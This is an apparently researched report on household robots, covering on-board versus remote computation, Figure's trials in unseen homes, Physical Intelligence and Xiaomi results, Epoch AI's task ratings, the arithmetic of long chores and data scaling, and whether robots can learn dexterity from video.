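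Generating images takes time, and the 1X World Model took longer to plan a movement than to carry it out. *Native Action-Prior Learning from Videos for World Action Models* (2026) contrasts DreamZero and LingBot-VA, which predict images while they control the robot, with Fast-WAM, which predicts images only during training and then produces just the actions.

*Motion Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that Fast-WAM's developers compared the two approaches and attributed most of the improvement in their experiments to the training. If that holds more widely, a home robot could benefit from training on video without needing the computing power to generate it. But it could not compare several predicted futures before acting, as Cosmos Policy, one of the models in the survey *Physical AI* (2026), does.

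World action models might also generate some of their own training examples, since they produce images and matching movements together. But a model that wrongly predicts how a wet plate behaves would then train on its own error. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* notes that existing models predict almost nothing except images. This is a serious limitation for handling dishes, because a camera may not capture where fingers touch a plate in a crowded rack, and images barely show how hard they grip.

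### What has to run on the robot

Whether a neural network can run outside the robot depends mostly on how long the robot can wait for its output. Running it on a remote computer can add delay and make the robot depend on a connection, but it does not count as remote human help.

Balance control has to run on the robot itself. System 0 sends a new command every millisecond, while the Wi-Fi link alone added 13 milliseconds in Physical Intelligence's π0 tests. A humanoid that relied on that link for balance would miss 13 commands while waiting for one response. The simple controllers that make each joint follow its target should also run on the robot.

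Action chunks allow more time for computation. π0 needed 73 milliseconds to produce one on an RTX 4090, a graphics card for home computers, or 86 milliseconds when a mobile robot connected to the computer over Wi-Fi. On an H100, a much more expensive data-centre processor, π0.7 needs 38 milliseconds in its simplest form and up to 127 with memory and subgoal images. Generating the subgoal images takes 1.25 seconds on four H100s, but the robot keeps moving while it waits.

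| Job | How often or how long | Where it can run |
|---|---|---|
| Balance in Helix 02 | 1,000 times a second | On the robot |
| Joint targets in Helix 02 | 200 times a second | Best on the robot |
| Action chunk in π0.7 | 38–127 milliseconds each | On the robot if the hardware fits, or on a nearby computer |
| Subgoal images in π0.7 | 1.25 seconds each time | On a remote computer |

To cope with the wait, π0.7 starts computing the next chunk while the robot is still carrying out the current one. It accounts for the movements the robot will make in the meantime, so the two chunks join smoothly. Physical Intelligence trained it for delays of up to 240 milliseconds. With all its features on, the model takes 127 milliseconds to compute, which leaves 113 for sending images out and receiving movements back. A computer elsewhere in the house should manage that easily. A distant data centre might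 manage it most of the time, but a household's internet connection can slow down without warning.

A robot that works in chunks reacts late even without network delay. If something happens just after π0.7 has received its camera images, the robot may finish 25 steps before the model receives new ones, then need another 127 milliseconds to respond. The total delay is about 0.63 seconds, longer than the roughly 0.43 seconds a plate takes to fall from a 90-centimetre worktop to the floor. With 15 steps and the simplest version of the model, the longest delay falls to about 0.34 seconds. Helix 02 issues new joint targets every 5 milliseconds, so it should be able to react sooner, although its cameras and processors also add some delay.

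A lost connection is more serious. A π0.7 chunk contains at most one second of movement, so a robot that relied on a remote computer would soon run out of movements to carry out. A wheeled robot could stop, but a legged one would still have to balance. Figure avoided this dependence in the original Helix by running both networks on the robot, on two low-power graphics processors. It also trained System 1 to work with slightly outdated information from System 2, the larger network, which takes longer to run.

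Running everything on board also keeps camera images in the house, but the models can only be as large as the robot's battery can power and its body can cool. A separate computer in the house, linked by Wi-Fi, could run a larger model and still keep the images at home, but the household would have to pay for it as well as the robot.

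## How well do robots do in homes they have never seen?

Robots can now do a few chores in homes that are new to them, but they fail too often for a household to depend on them. In trials that Figure ran itself and published in September 2026, its humanoids completed 56% of their attempts at tidying toys, folding towels and making beds in 30 unseen homes. The research organisation Epoch AI, which produced the main independent assessment, reviewed evidence of this kind and judged robots far from ready for most household tasks.

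### Figure's trials in 30 homes

Figure rented the homes in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to its chief executive, who announced the results on X with four hours of video (Adcock, 2026). The robots ran Helix 2.5, the successor to Helix 02. Figure had collected no data in these homes. It had set aside the toys, towels and bedding before the experiments began, and an AI model and then human reviewers checked that none appeared in the recordings used to teach the tasks. The robots used whatever sofas, beds and folding surfaces each home had.

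The robots had already been trained on the chores. According to PyTorchKR's *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026), a Korean account of the announcement, Figure first trained Helix 2.5 on Index, its collection of data on human behaviour, and then on recordings of each chore from other places. This produced three versions of the model, one per chore, and each was used unchanged in all 30 homes.

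The Chinese report *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (智东西, 2026) adds that Helix 2.5 needed half as much task-specific data as Helix 02. That should make it cheaper to teach a new chore, but each chore still needs its own recordings with this method.

Figure ran 140 trials of each chore with Helix 2.5 and another 140 with a comparison model of the same design, trained on the same chore recordings but not on Index.

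| Chore | What counted as success | Time limit | Helix 2.5 | Without Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a living room | All 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket | 1 minute per toy | 56 of 140 (40%) | 7 of 140 (5%) |
| Folding towels | Four towels folded and in a basket | 3 minutes per towel | 87 of 140 (62%) | 12 of 140 (9%) |
| Making a bed | Both pillows and both top corners of the duvet in place, duvet smooth | 1 minute per pillow and per side of the duvet | 94 of 140 (67%) | 16 of 140 (11%) |
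| All three | | | 237 of 420 (56%) | 35 of 420 (8%) |

Figure's text gives 9% for the comparison model, but the counts in its chart come to 8.3%.

Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama en* (2026) reports that Figure fixed the scoring criteria in advance and gave no partial credit. A towel's four corners had to meet to within an inch, and a trial counted as a failure if a person had to step in for safety. The evaluations were blind, so a scorer's preference for one model should not have influenced the result. Staff threw the toys around the room and crumpled the towels instead of arranging them in set positions. These conditions make the 56% much more informative than a video of a successful run.

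Each home had four or five trials of each chore on average. If the 420 trials were independent, the margin of error would be about ±5 percentage points for the overall rate and ±8 for tidying. But trials in the same home resemble one another, so the true uncertainty is larger.

Tidying has the lowest score, but this may be mainly because it has the most parts. If each toy is a separate chance to fail, a 40% success rate over 14 toys means the robot handles about 94% of them correctly. By the same calculation, it correctly folds about 89% of towels and correctly places about 91% of pillows and duvet corners. A failed tidying run might therefore leave only one or two toys on the floor, which many owners would accept, although a run that ended in a safety intervention could leave many more.

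The robots were also slow. 智东西 reports that the robot in Figure's video took more than five minutes to fold four towels, or over 75 seconds each. That is well within Figure's limit, and it would hardly matter if nobody were home. 智东西 also reports that the robot missed the last object in a tidying run, then changed its angle and tried again without help.

### What the 9% comparison can and cannot establish

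The comparison model started from random numbers and had to learn to see, move and do the chore from the chore recordings alone. Its 8% or 9% therefore shows how badly a robot does in new homes with almost no general preparation, and the rise to 56% is good evidence that training on human behaviour transfers to a humanoid.

The comparison does not show that training on human behaviour prepares a robot better than the usual method. Most developers start with a vision-language model already trained on web data, as Figure did for Helix 02. Such a model, trained on the same chore recordings, would have been harder to beat, and comparing against it would have been more useful to anyone choosing between the two methods.

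Gulf News cautions that the results are company figures without independent peer review. Some of Figure's competitors say that the model does not really generalise, according to the headline of 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026). Figure's counts for new homes and new objects are hard to reconcile with that claim, unless the test homes resembled the training locations more than the company suggests. The trials don't show whether the model can generalise to new chores, because Figure did not test any.

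The homes were also easier in some respects than homes where families live. Figure chose the chores and supplied the objects, and a rented house may contain fewer surprises. Gulf News points out that a household robot would have to work safely around children, pets, stairs and hot appliances. According to Market Business News, Figure itself cautions that general humanoid robotics is not solved.

### Physical Intelligence's tests in new homes

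Physical Intelligence had worked on the same problem in 2025 with its model π0.5. According to *Where Autonomy Works*, an assessment for Epoch AI (Rivière and Denain, 2026), the model learned from data from about 104 homes. In new homes, it performed nearly as well as a model trained on data from the test homes themselves. This suggests that, with enough variety in training, robots may fail mainly because of weaknesses they also have in familiar homes, rather than because a home is new. Rivière and Denain add that π0.5 often did not succeed on the first try.

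To find out where this ability came from, Physical Intelligence trained versions of π0.5, each without one of its data sources. The company measured how often each version followed the instruction and how often it succeeded, both in cases similar to its training and in less familiar ones.

| Training data | Followed the instruction, familiar cases | Succeeded, familiar cases | Followed the instruction, unfamiliar cases |
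|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 86% | 83% | 94% |
| No web data | 86% | 82% | 80% |
| No data from other kinds of robot | 74% | 67% | 67% |
| No data from stationary robots in many other homes | 66% | 57% | 33% |

Removing the web data made almost no difference in familiar cases, but the robot followed fewer instructions in unfamiliar ones. Recordings from many other homes mattered most, even though the robots that made them could not drive around. Without these recordings, the robot followed only a third of instructions in unfamiliar cases.

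The full model did better on unfamiliar cases than on familiar ones, so the two sets probably differed in difficulty, and comparing numbers within each column is safer. Following an instruction also doesn't mean completing it, since a robot can reach for the right cup and then drop it.

### New instructions, appliances and bodies

For *π0.7*, Physical Intelligence tested a wider range of new conditions. Robots in four unseen kitchens and two unseen bedrooms had to follow sequences of three to six instructions for tasks such as tidying items, using furniture and cleaning up spills. The company reports a high success rate and a clear improvement over π0.5 and its successor, π0.6. These tests measure how well a robot follows step-by-step instructions, not how well it plans.

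Some instructions, such as "pick up an object I would use to eat soup", described objects indirectly. π0.7 handled these better than earlier models did, and better still when it used generated images of the intended result. The company concedes that it is hard to measure how new an instruction is because the training data are so broad.

In two tests, the instructions went against the robot's usual behaviour. In one, the experimenters told it to put rubbish in the tub and dishes in the bin, the reverse of what robots always did in the training recordings. The other was the test in which a robot had to move food from the microwave back to the fridge. A model that had only learned what usually happens in such a scene would repeat the familiar action whatever the instruction. π0.7 followed the unusual instructions much more often than its predecessors did.

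Physical Intelligence also tried π0.7 on a robot for which it had no laundry recordings, although the model already knew the chore from other robots. The robot, a pair of UR5e industrial arms, is larger and heavier than the company's usual arms, has a different gripper and needs different movements. π0.7 folded a T-shirt with it about as well as expert human operators did by remote control on their first attempts. The result is impressive, but first attempts are a fairly low bar, because the operators would presumably have improved with practice.

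The robots needed more help with new appliances. A person had to coach π0.7 step by step through toasting a bagel, as with the air fryer.

Physical Intelligence says π0.7 can make espresso, build boxes and do laundry "out of the box", because it matched specialised models without extra training for each task. But its general training already included those tasks. For some other jobs, including peeling vegetables and replacing a bin bag, the company reports how much of the task the robot completed rather than how often it finished, so those results are not comparable with Figure's 56%.

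### Epoch AI's assessment of fourteen tasks

Rivière and Denain cover a much wider range of work than Figure's trials. They chose 14 tasks for their economic relevance, for whether the skills would be useful elsewhere, and for whether there were enough demonstrations or deployments to judge. For each task they assessed whichever robot did it best, whatever its shape. They considered reliability, speed, cost and whether the skill transferred to new places and objects, then placed each task in one of five categories:

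- **Early research stage:** robots have shown only fragments of the task.
- **Significant limits in lab:** robots have shown individual skills, but under severe constraints.
- **Validated in lab:** robots have most of the required abilities and are reasonably reliable in controlled conditions.
- **Pilot deployment:** robots do the task in the real world, within a limited area or scope.
- **Production deployment:** robots do the task commercially and have proven economic value.

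Their ratings date from February 2026.

| Task | Rating | Main evidence or limitation |
|---|---|---|
| **Industrial** | | |
| Connect cables inside a PC | Significant limits in lab | Robots had plugged cables into easily reached ports, but not inside a cramped case |
| Assemble IKEA furniture | Early research stage | One robot positioned planks while a person did the screwing |
| Insert small objects precisely | Significant limits in lab | Keys, earphones and laces, with no proof of transfer to new ones |
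| Sort packages on a conveyor | Validated in lab | About 95% accuracy over an hour, at a quarter of human speed |
| Pick items of varying weight and fragility | Production deployment | Over 99% reliability in warehouses |
| **Household** | | |
| Cook simple meals | Early research stage | Separate skills, but no complete pasta dish or salad |
| Water plants | Significant limits in lab | Water on the leaves and the floor |
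| Clean a kitchen | Significant limits in lab | Parts of the job, but no robot did all of it |
| Take out the rubbish | Significant limits in lab | No robot had closed the bag |
| Fold basic laundry | Validated in lab | Good results on simple items, with some transfer to new homes |
| Tidy a bedroom | Validated in lab | All parts shown, including in new homes, but often not at the first try |
| **Navigation** | | |
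| Transport a person inside a building | Pilot deployment | Autonomous wheelchairs at Narita Airport |
| Deliver food | Pilot deployment | Real deliveries in small areas |
| Manoeuvre underwater | Production deployment | Commercial inspections by several operators |

All three navigation tasks had reached at least the pilot stage, but no household task had. Rivière and Denain explain that navigation is more forgiving because a robot can be ten centimetres off course when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. Warehouse picking also requires contact with objects, but a company can design the warehouse around the robot, whereas a household will not rearrange its kitchen for one.

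Robots seem to fold laundry more reliably when the items and the location are familiar. A robot from the American company DYNA Robotics folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours, with a 99.4% success rate and no human intervention. Over three months, DYNA's robots also folded more than 200,000 towels for commercial customers, who accepted 99% of them. A robot that folded each towel correctly 99% of the time would complete a set of four in 96% of attempts, compared with 62% for Figure's Helix 2.5. This comparison is rough because the companies used different robots and standards. But DYNA's towels were uniform and its robots stayed in one place, whereas Figure's robots handled new towels in new houses.

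Clothes are harder. Physical Intelligence reported 95% success on T-shirts and shorts but 75% on items such as jeans. Jeans took its robots at least ten times as long as they take a person, and an inside-out T-shirt took about twenty times as long.

The later results do not change Epoch AI's assessment much. Figure's trials cover towels, beds and toys, which belong to the two household tasks that Rivière and Denain had rated highest. The trials strengthen the case that a humanoid can do this work and that the skills transfer to new homes. For the rubbish task, Rivière and Denain had found no robot that removed a bag from an indoor bin, a gap that π0.7 seems to fill. There is still much less evidence that robots can cook a whole meal or clean a whole kitchen.

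Epoch AI is independent of the robot makers, but it did not run the robots itself. It relied largely on company videos and papers, along with interviews with roboticists, so its independence lies mainly in how it judged the evidence. It could not count any failures that a company left out of a video.

### Has the robot learned the skill or the scene?

A robot can pass a test because it understands the task or because the test closely resembles its training. Rivière and Denain describe a Physical Intelligence robot that unlocked a door and a lockbox with a key. It turned the key to the right angle without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had learned the position of those particular locks. It might have failed with a different lock.

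They found that developers seldom measured how well skills transferred to new conditions. Most demonstrations involved robots trained for one task in one setting, often with only a few kinds of object and with people resetting the scene between attempts. Even tests in new homes can leave out other unfamiliar conditions. For example, Physical Intelligence's robots had cleaned counters in unseen homes, but the company had not tested whether they could handle different amounts of dried food or a nearly full dishwasher.

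Researchers have built shared tests for different parts of this problem. LIBERO-PRO changes features of LIBERO, a well-known set of simulated tasks, such as the objects, their positions and the wording of instructions, so that a model that has memorised the original scenes should fail. The BEHAVIOR challenge tests all competitors on long household activities in simulated homes under the same conditions. Simulation makes these tests easy to repeat, but it only approximates how cloth folds or how a wet plate slips.

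RoboArena compares models on real robots. Evaluators at several universities run two models on the same type of robot arm, without knowing which is which, and judge which did better. The evaluators choose the tasks and do the scoring instead of the developers. But RoboArena mainly ranks models against one another, and its arms do not move around a house. A test for buyers would combine RoboArena's blind, independent scoring with Figure's unseen homes and whole-task success rates.

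### The arithmetic of a long chore

Long chores are demanding because they require many actions in sequence. In Figure's four-minute video of Helix 02's dishwasher run, the robot carries out 61 actions. When its hands are full, it closes a drawer with its hip and lifts the dishwasher door with its foot. Figure says the sequence included "implicit error recovery".

Unlike the later trials with Helix 2.5, this was not a test in an unseen home. Infobae reports that Helix 02 depended on data from the places where it would work. Rivière and Denain write that Figure's dishwasher demonstrations included plates, bowls and glasses but no small cutlery, and that the robot was about 40% slower than a person.

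Suppose that each action succeeds with probability p, that errors are independent and that the robot cannot correct them. The chance of completing n actions is then

P = pⁿ

If any error makes the task fail, a robot that makes one error in 100 actions would complete the 61-action dishwasher task only about 54% of the time. To complete it 95% of the time, the robot would need to get 99.92% of its actions right, or make about one error in 1,200.

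A single successful video is weak evidence of where a robot stands on this scale. A robot that completed the run only one time in ten would need ten attempts on average to produce a clean video, or about 40 minutes of robot time. It is therefore worth asking how many attempts Figure made, though this doesn't imply that it needed many.

The formula is too pessimistic for a robot that notices its mistakes. Let q be the chance of an error in each action and r the share of errors that the robot corrects. The chance of finishing becomes

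P = (1 − q(1 − r))ⁿ

| Errors per 100 actions | Share of errors corrected | Chance of completing 61 actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 54% |
| 1 | 50% | 74% |
| 1 | 90% | 94% |
| 3 | None | 16% |
| 3 | 90% | 83% |

A robot that makes three times as many errors as another but corrects 90% of them finishes far more often than the other robot if that one cannot correct any. The error-prone robot would make about two errors per run and might lose only a few seconds on each. Teaching robots to recover from errors may therefore improve their performance on long chores faster than making every grasp more precise.

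A robot can recover from dropping a spoon, but not from breaking a glass. Rivière and Denain point out that some cooking errors can't be undone because the food keeps cooking while the robot tries again. The robot also has to notice the mistake, which is harder when a plate is only slightly unstable or a pan still has grease on it.

### What the success rate means for a household

With a 56% success rate, a robot that attempts five chores a day would fail at about two of them. If failures are independent, it would complete all five on 6% of days, or about twice a month. The following table gives the same calculation for higher success rates.

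| Success rate per chore | Failures with five chores a day | Days on which all five succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 56% | About two a day | 6% |
| 90% | One every two days | 59% |
| 95% | One every four days | 77% |
| 99% | One every twenty days | 95% |

Rivière and Denain estimate that more than 90% reliability at folding laundry and cleaning would be enough to open a large consumer market, even at a price of about $20,000. That threshold seems more plausible for laundry than for dishes, where a failure every two days could soon become expensive.

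A robot's usefulness also depends on how its failures are spread across homes. Figure's overall success rate of 56% could mean that the robot succeeds a little over half the time in every home, or that it nearly always succeeds in 17 homes and nearly always fails in the other 13. In the first case, allowing a second attempt would raise the success rate to about 81%. In the second, the robot would be almost reliable enough for some families, but it could not handle other families' beds however often it tried.

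## Will more data and larger models close the gap?

Robots improve with more training data and larger models, but in the most detailed experiment, each doubling of the data removed only about a fifth of the failures. At that rate, training a reliable household robot would take far more recordings than anyone has made, unless developers find recordings that improve it more per hour.

Optimists point to language models, whose errors fell in a regular pattern, called a scaling law, as developers added text, computing power and parameters. If robots follow a scaling law too, developers can estimate how much data a given success rate requires and then collect it. Robots already sold would supply some of that data, each from a different home. According to The Robot Report, Elon Musk and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, believe an approach like the one used for language models will make humanoids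 able to serve as household butlers within a few years.

### What the scaling experiments measured

Success on real tasks is much better evidence of a robot's ability than accurate movement prediction, because a robot can drop a plate even when its model predicts movements well. Prediction accuracy is the easiest thing to measure, since it can be tested on recordings the model has not seen, without running a robot.

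The Chinese electronics company Xiaomi measured the effects of both more data and larger models. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) presents a VLA that learned from over 100,000 hours of people doing tasks with handheld grippers in homes, offices, industrial sites and outdoors. Because of computing limits, the scaling experiment used only about 20,000 hours. Xiaomi trained a 5-billion-parameter model on an eighth, a quarter, half and all of those hours. The prediction error fell as the data grew. With the two smallest sets, the error rose again later in training, a sign that the model had begun to memorise its examples.

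Xiaomi then gave every version the same further training on robot recordings and tested each one on real robots, which had to store shoes, pack a bag, organise a table and tidy a sofa. The robots had trained on these four tasks, but the rooms and objects were new.

| Gripper recordings used in training | Success rate on real robots |
|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| About 2,500 hours | 53% |
| About 10,000 hours | 69% |
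| About 20,000 hours | 75% |

Larger models also succeeded more often, but with diminishing returns. Going from 2.6 to 5.1 billion parameters raised the success rate from 61% to 75%, but doubling the size again to 10.5 billion added only four percentage points.

LingBot-VLA provides a second curve based on real tasks. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* reports that success on 25 tasks kept rising, with no sign of levelling off, as the teleoperated recordings increased from 3,000 to 20,000 hours. But the success rate was still far below what a household would accept. On the full set of 100 tabletop tasks, the final model completed about 17% of its trials and scored 35% with partial credit. The best competing model completed 13%.

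Generalist, a startup in San Mateo, California, makes bolder claims. It set out to establish scaling laws for robots in *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* (November 2025), and has since said that every zero-shot task it tracked improved with scale. The press report *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* describes the measure used for the GEN-0 curve as "post-training performance", which could mean either success on a robot or prediction error. The curve is therefore weaker evidence than Xiaomi's about how often a robot would finish a chore.

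GEN-0's successor, GEN-1, learned from more than 500,000 hours of recordings. Remix Reality's *GEN-1 Foundation Model Boosts Robot Reliability and Speed* (2026) reports success rates of up to 99% on some tasks, after about one hour of robot data for each. Machine Heart's *Generalist’s GEN-1 Robot Model Achieves 99% Task Success and Emergent Physical Reasoning* gives GEN-0's average success rate as 64%. The rise from 64% to 99% does not isolate the effect of data, because Generalist also changed its later training, its reinforcement learning and the way the model runs. According to The Robot Report, the company concedes that GEN-1 cannot do every task and that some tasks need a success rate above 99% to be useful.

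### How far the curve would have to go

Xiaomi's results allow a rough extrapolation. Between 2,500 and 20,000 hours, the data doubled three times and the failure rate fell from 47% to 25%. Each doubling therefore removed about 19% of the remaining failures. If the trend continued, the failure rate would be

25% × 0.81ᵈ

where d is the number of further doublings.

| Success rate | Further doublings | Hours of recordings |
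|---|---|---|
| 75% (measured) | 0 | 20,000 |
| 90% | 4.4 | About 400,000 |
| 95% | 7.6 | About 4 million |
| 99% | 15.3 | About 800 million |

Generalist has already collected more data than the 90% row calls for, but the 99% row calls for about 1,600 times as much as Generalist has. These projections are based on a few data points from four tasks, and a small change in the slope would change the amount in the last row by a large factor.

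They also assume that only the quantity of data changes. Developers can also reach 99% by having a robot practise a single task intensively, as DYNA did with napkins. That works well for a laundry business, but a household needs high reliability on dozens of chores in a home the robot has never seen, and nobody has yet shown how far practice on one chore carries over to the rest.

Xiaomi's curve is weak evidence about new tasks, since its robots had trained on all four. The company's results on RoboCasa365, a set of simulated kitchen tasks, give some idea of how much harder new tasks are. The model succeeded in 80% of trials on short tasks and 57% on longer ones when it had trained on them, but only 32% on longer tasks that combined familiar skills in new ways. The next best model succeeded in 15% of trials on those new combinations, so success rates are rising quickly but are still low.

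### Where the recordings come from

Collecting data by teleoperation is slow because each hour of data occupies an operator and a robot for an hour. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* adds that these recordings tend to cover a narrow range of tasks and places.

Handheld and wearable devices let people record training data without a robot. Xiaomi's workers did the task with a handheld gripper while cameras recorded the scene, and Generalist uses wearable pincers that it calls "data hands". People can take these devices almost anywhere. Labelling the recordings used to be a bottleneck, but Xiaomi used an AI model to describe what changed in each short clip, and labelled all 100,000 hours in roughly two weeks. The company still needed about 10,000 hours of other training data, including more than 7,200 hours from its own robots, to adapt the model trained on these recordings to robot arms and to the way people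 normally phrase requests.

Video of people at home could be cheaper still. Figure's *Project Go-Big* describes a partnership with Brookfield, a property company that owns over 100,000 homes, to record people's everyday activities. In the first result, a Figure robot learned from human video alone to walk to the fridge or the kitchen table when asked. That takes much less precision than taking an egg out of the fridge. Figure's later collection, Index, appears to continue this effort, and it raised Helix 2.5's score in new homes from about 9% to 56%.

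Human video seems to help a robot learn to handle objects only if the robot has already learned from varied robot data. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues trained versions of π0.5 on different shares of the scenes and tasks in Physical Intelligence's robot data. They then added three to five hours of human recordings for each of four new situations. The recordings didn't help versions trained on none or a quarter of the scenes and tasks, but they clearly improved versions trained on three quarters or more.

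In tests on real robots trained with the full training mixture, adding human recordings raised the success rate from 32% to 71% at tidying a spice rack, and from 25% to 50% at tidying the top of a dresser. Adding recordings of people sorting eggs by colour, which no robot in the training data had done, raised the robot's sorting accuracy from 57% to 78%.

Kareer and colleagues describe the homes in the two tidying tests as unseen, but they had collected the human recordings in those same homes, so the model lacked only robot data from them. An owner might one day teach a robot this way, by wearing cameras while tidying up for a few hours. Still, success in these homes is a weaker result than success in a home where nobody has recorded anything.

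Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) rely more heavily on video in *Large Video Planner Enables Generalizable Robot Control*. They trained a model on 1.4 million short clips of people and robots handling things. Given one camera image and an instruction, the model generates a video of a hand doing the task. Other software then reconstructs the hand's movement in three dimensions and converts it into movements for a robot hand. The researchers report that real robots completed tasks this way in uncontrolled surroundings.

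Simulation can produce unlimited data at little cost, and Figure used it to teach Helix 02 to balance. It works much less well for teaching robots to use their hands. Ken Goldberg (2025) explains in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* that grasping depends on tiny deformations and on friction that varies with an object's microscopic surface. Engineers can hardly measure these effects, let alone simulate them, and an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

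The last source of data is robots themselves, as they work or practise. Tesla collects driving data from millions of cars, but it has no comparable fleet of Optimus robots. To address this, Musk described a planned "Optimus Academy" on the company's third-quarter earnings call in 2026, where 10,000 to 20,000 robots would practise a wide range of tasks. Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves* reports that every robot from the Fremont production line will contribute training data. The academy's value will depend on how varied the practice is, since 20,000 robots in identical rooms would learn less about homes than a smaller number in real homes.

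### The 100,000-year data gap

Goldberg accepts that data will eventually produce general-purpose robots, but he questions how long it will take. A person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. In August 2025, the largest reported set of robot data held about one year of recordings, which many robots and operators had taken just under a year to collect. Goldberg concludes that, at that pace, a robot with as much data as ChatGPT would be ready in 100,000 years.

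A year has 8,766 hours, so 100,000 years is about 877 million hours. The time needed to record that much depends mainly on the number of robots.

| Robots | Hours of recording per robot each day | Time to reach 877 million hours |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 24 years |
| 20,000 | 10 | 12 years |
| 1 million | 10 | 3 months |
| 1 million | 1 | 2.4 years |

The Optimus Academy would fall between the first two rows. The last row is more realistic for household robots, since few families have ten hours of chores a day. A million robots would make the gap look small, but companies will not sell a million until the robots are useful, and the robots may not be useful until they have the data. Goldberg himself notes that general-purpose robots cannot supply the data because they do not exist yet.

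Goldberg's solution is to start with narrow jobs that customers will pay for. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, makes machines that sort parcels. Over four years they sorted more than 100 million parcels and recorded 22 years' worth of data, which helped Ambi move on to stacking. The machines combine learned models with what he calls "good old-fashioned engineering", meaning separate, testable modules for geometry, motion planning and control. Goldberg has a commercial interest in this approach, but Ambi does show that robots can cover their costs while they collect data. A household equivalent might only fold laundry and tidy floors at first, but it would have to do both well enough for people to keep it.

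The gap has also narrowed since he wrote. GEN-1's 500,000 hours come to 57 years, so the largest known collections have grown from one year of data to dozens within months. The remaining gap would be a factor of about 1,750. Closing it would take a little over three years if the largest collection grew tenfold every year, or almost eleven if it doubled every year. Paying people $20 an hour to record the rest with handheld devices would cost about $17.5 billion in wages alone.

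Goldberg could reasonably reject this comparison, because he counts only video paired with a robot's motion commands, and most of GEN-1's data comes from people wearing pincers. Xiaomi's results suggest that such recordings still help robots a great deal.

### Why raw hours are a poor measure

The figure of 877 million hours reflects how much data language and vision models were trained on, and nobody knows whether a robot needs as much. A VLA starts from a model already trained on web data, but it still has to learn about weight, friction and force, which the web hardly covers.

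Variety in the training data matters more than the number of hours recorded. Ambi's 22 years of parcel data would probably do little for a robot making a bed, and the thousandth hour of folding identical hotel towels adds almost nothing to what a robot learns from the first hundred. Physical Intelligence's tests of π0.5 without recordings from many other homes support this, as do Kareer and colleagues' results.

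Physical Intelligence's laundry experiment with quality labels showed that data quality matters too. A recording of a robot that slips, detects the error and recovers may be as useful as many hours of smooth folding, because robots need to recover from mistakes to complete long chores.

A model with better preparation also learns more from each hour of new data. Xiaomi fine-tuned its model on four difficult new tasks, using an average of less than ten hours of demonstrations per task. The model succeeded in 75% of trials, compared with 40% for π0.5 with the same data. Generalist claims that its newer model, GEN-1.5, can pick up a task from as little as 12 seconds of demonstration. If that holds for ordinary chores, families could teach their robots many odd jobs that no company has recorded. The claim does not cover how reliably the robot then performs the task.

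More informative measures would be the number of different homes, objects and tasks in a dataset, and how much each addition reduces failures in unseen homes.

### Can a robot learn dexterity from video?

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist whose companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and the Baxter factory robot, argues in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* that developers are collecting the wrong data. He singles out Figure, which had announced that it would teach robots new skills from first-person video, and Tesla, whose workers were wearing helmets and backpacks with five cameras while they folded T-shirts and picked things up. Such videos show where the fingers go, but not how hard they press or whether an object has begun to slip.

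His argument begins with the successes of machine learning. Speech recognition, image labelling and language models learned from data that engineers had already put into a form that kept what mattered, even though they appear to learn from raw data. Telephone engineers had worked out which parts of a sound people need to understand speech. Cameras preserve the layout of a scene, and writing preserves language. People developed these technologies to send sounds, pictures and words to others far away. No equivalent exists for touch, so nobody can record what a hand feels and play it back to someone else.

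The missing information is substantial. A human hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, with roughly 1,000 in each fingertip. Some detect the faint vibrations of an object starting to slip, and sensors in the muscles register force. Brooks describes two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In one, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, her fingertips are numbed, and she fumbles and drops matches and needs about four times as long.

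The woman does still light the match, so the experiment shows that touch makes handling much faster and surer, but not that the task is impossible without it. A robot that took four times as long to do the dishes might still be worth having if it broke nothing. However, the comparison overstates what a robot without touch could do, because the woman could still feel with the rest of her hand and had a lifetime of practice.

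Brooks also has doubts about what robots learn. Most models go straight from the current sensor readings to the next movement, whereas people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. π0.7 chooses a subtask before it moves, which is a step towards planning, but it bases that choice on images and text, not touch. Brooks has a stake in the dispute, because his current company makes wheeled warehouse robots and investors have asked him why they should fund those when humanoids are coming.

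The best reply to Brooks is that robots without a sense of touch keep doing more than his argument suggests they should. He endorses his colleague Benjie Holson's explanation that towels and T-shirts are easy because a robot can pinch them, see whether it has hold of them, and be one to three centimetres off without spoiling the result. That explanation fits Figure's results with towels and beds better than it fits Xiaomi's results. Xiaomi's tasks with the most contact gained most from the gripper recordings, and success at tidying shoes rose from zero to 75%. After about ten hours of demonstrations, Xiaomi's robot refilled a printer with paper in seven of ten trials, while the best competing model succeeded in two.

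Handheld grippers may explain part of this. The person holding one feels the resistance of a drawer or a shoe and adjusts the movement, so the recorded movement reflects the force even though the force itself isn't recorded. Video of bare hands provides less information. In a small but direct confirmation of Brooks's point, Kareer and colleagues found it hard to tell from video how far a hand was open while it held something, so their robots had to learn when to open and close the gripper from robot data alone.

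Figure and 1X have taken another approach by building robot hands that can feel. Robots with such hands can record touch while they work, so an hour of their practice is more valuable than an hour of video. But touch data may be hard to share, because each company's sensors differ and there is no common format like those for photographs.

Researchers are also working on ways to collect touch data from people. Brooks praises a device from Pulkit Agrawal's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The user wears a glove with a robot hand fixed about ten centimetres away, and the robot hand copies every finger movement. The robot hand's sensors record what it touches, while the user feels some of the force through the joints. The recordings combine skilled human movements with touch data from a robot hand, but someone has to wear the device for every hour of data.

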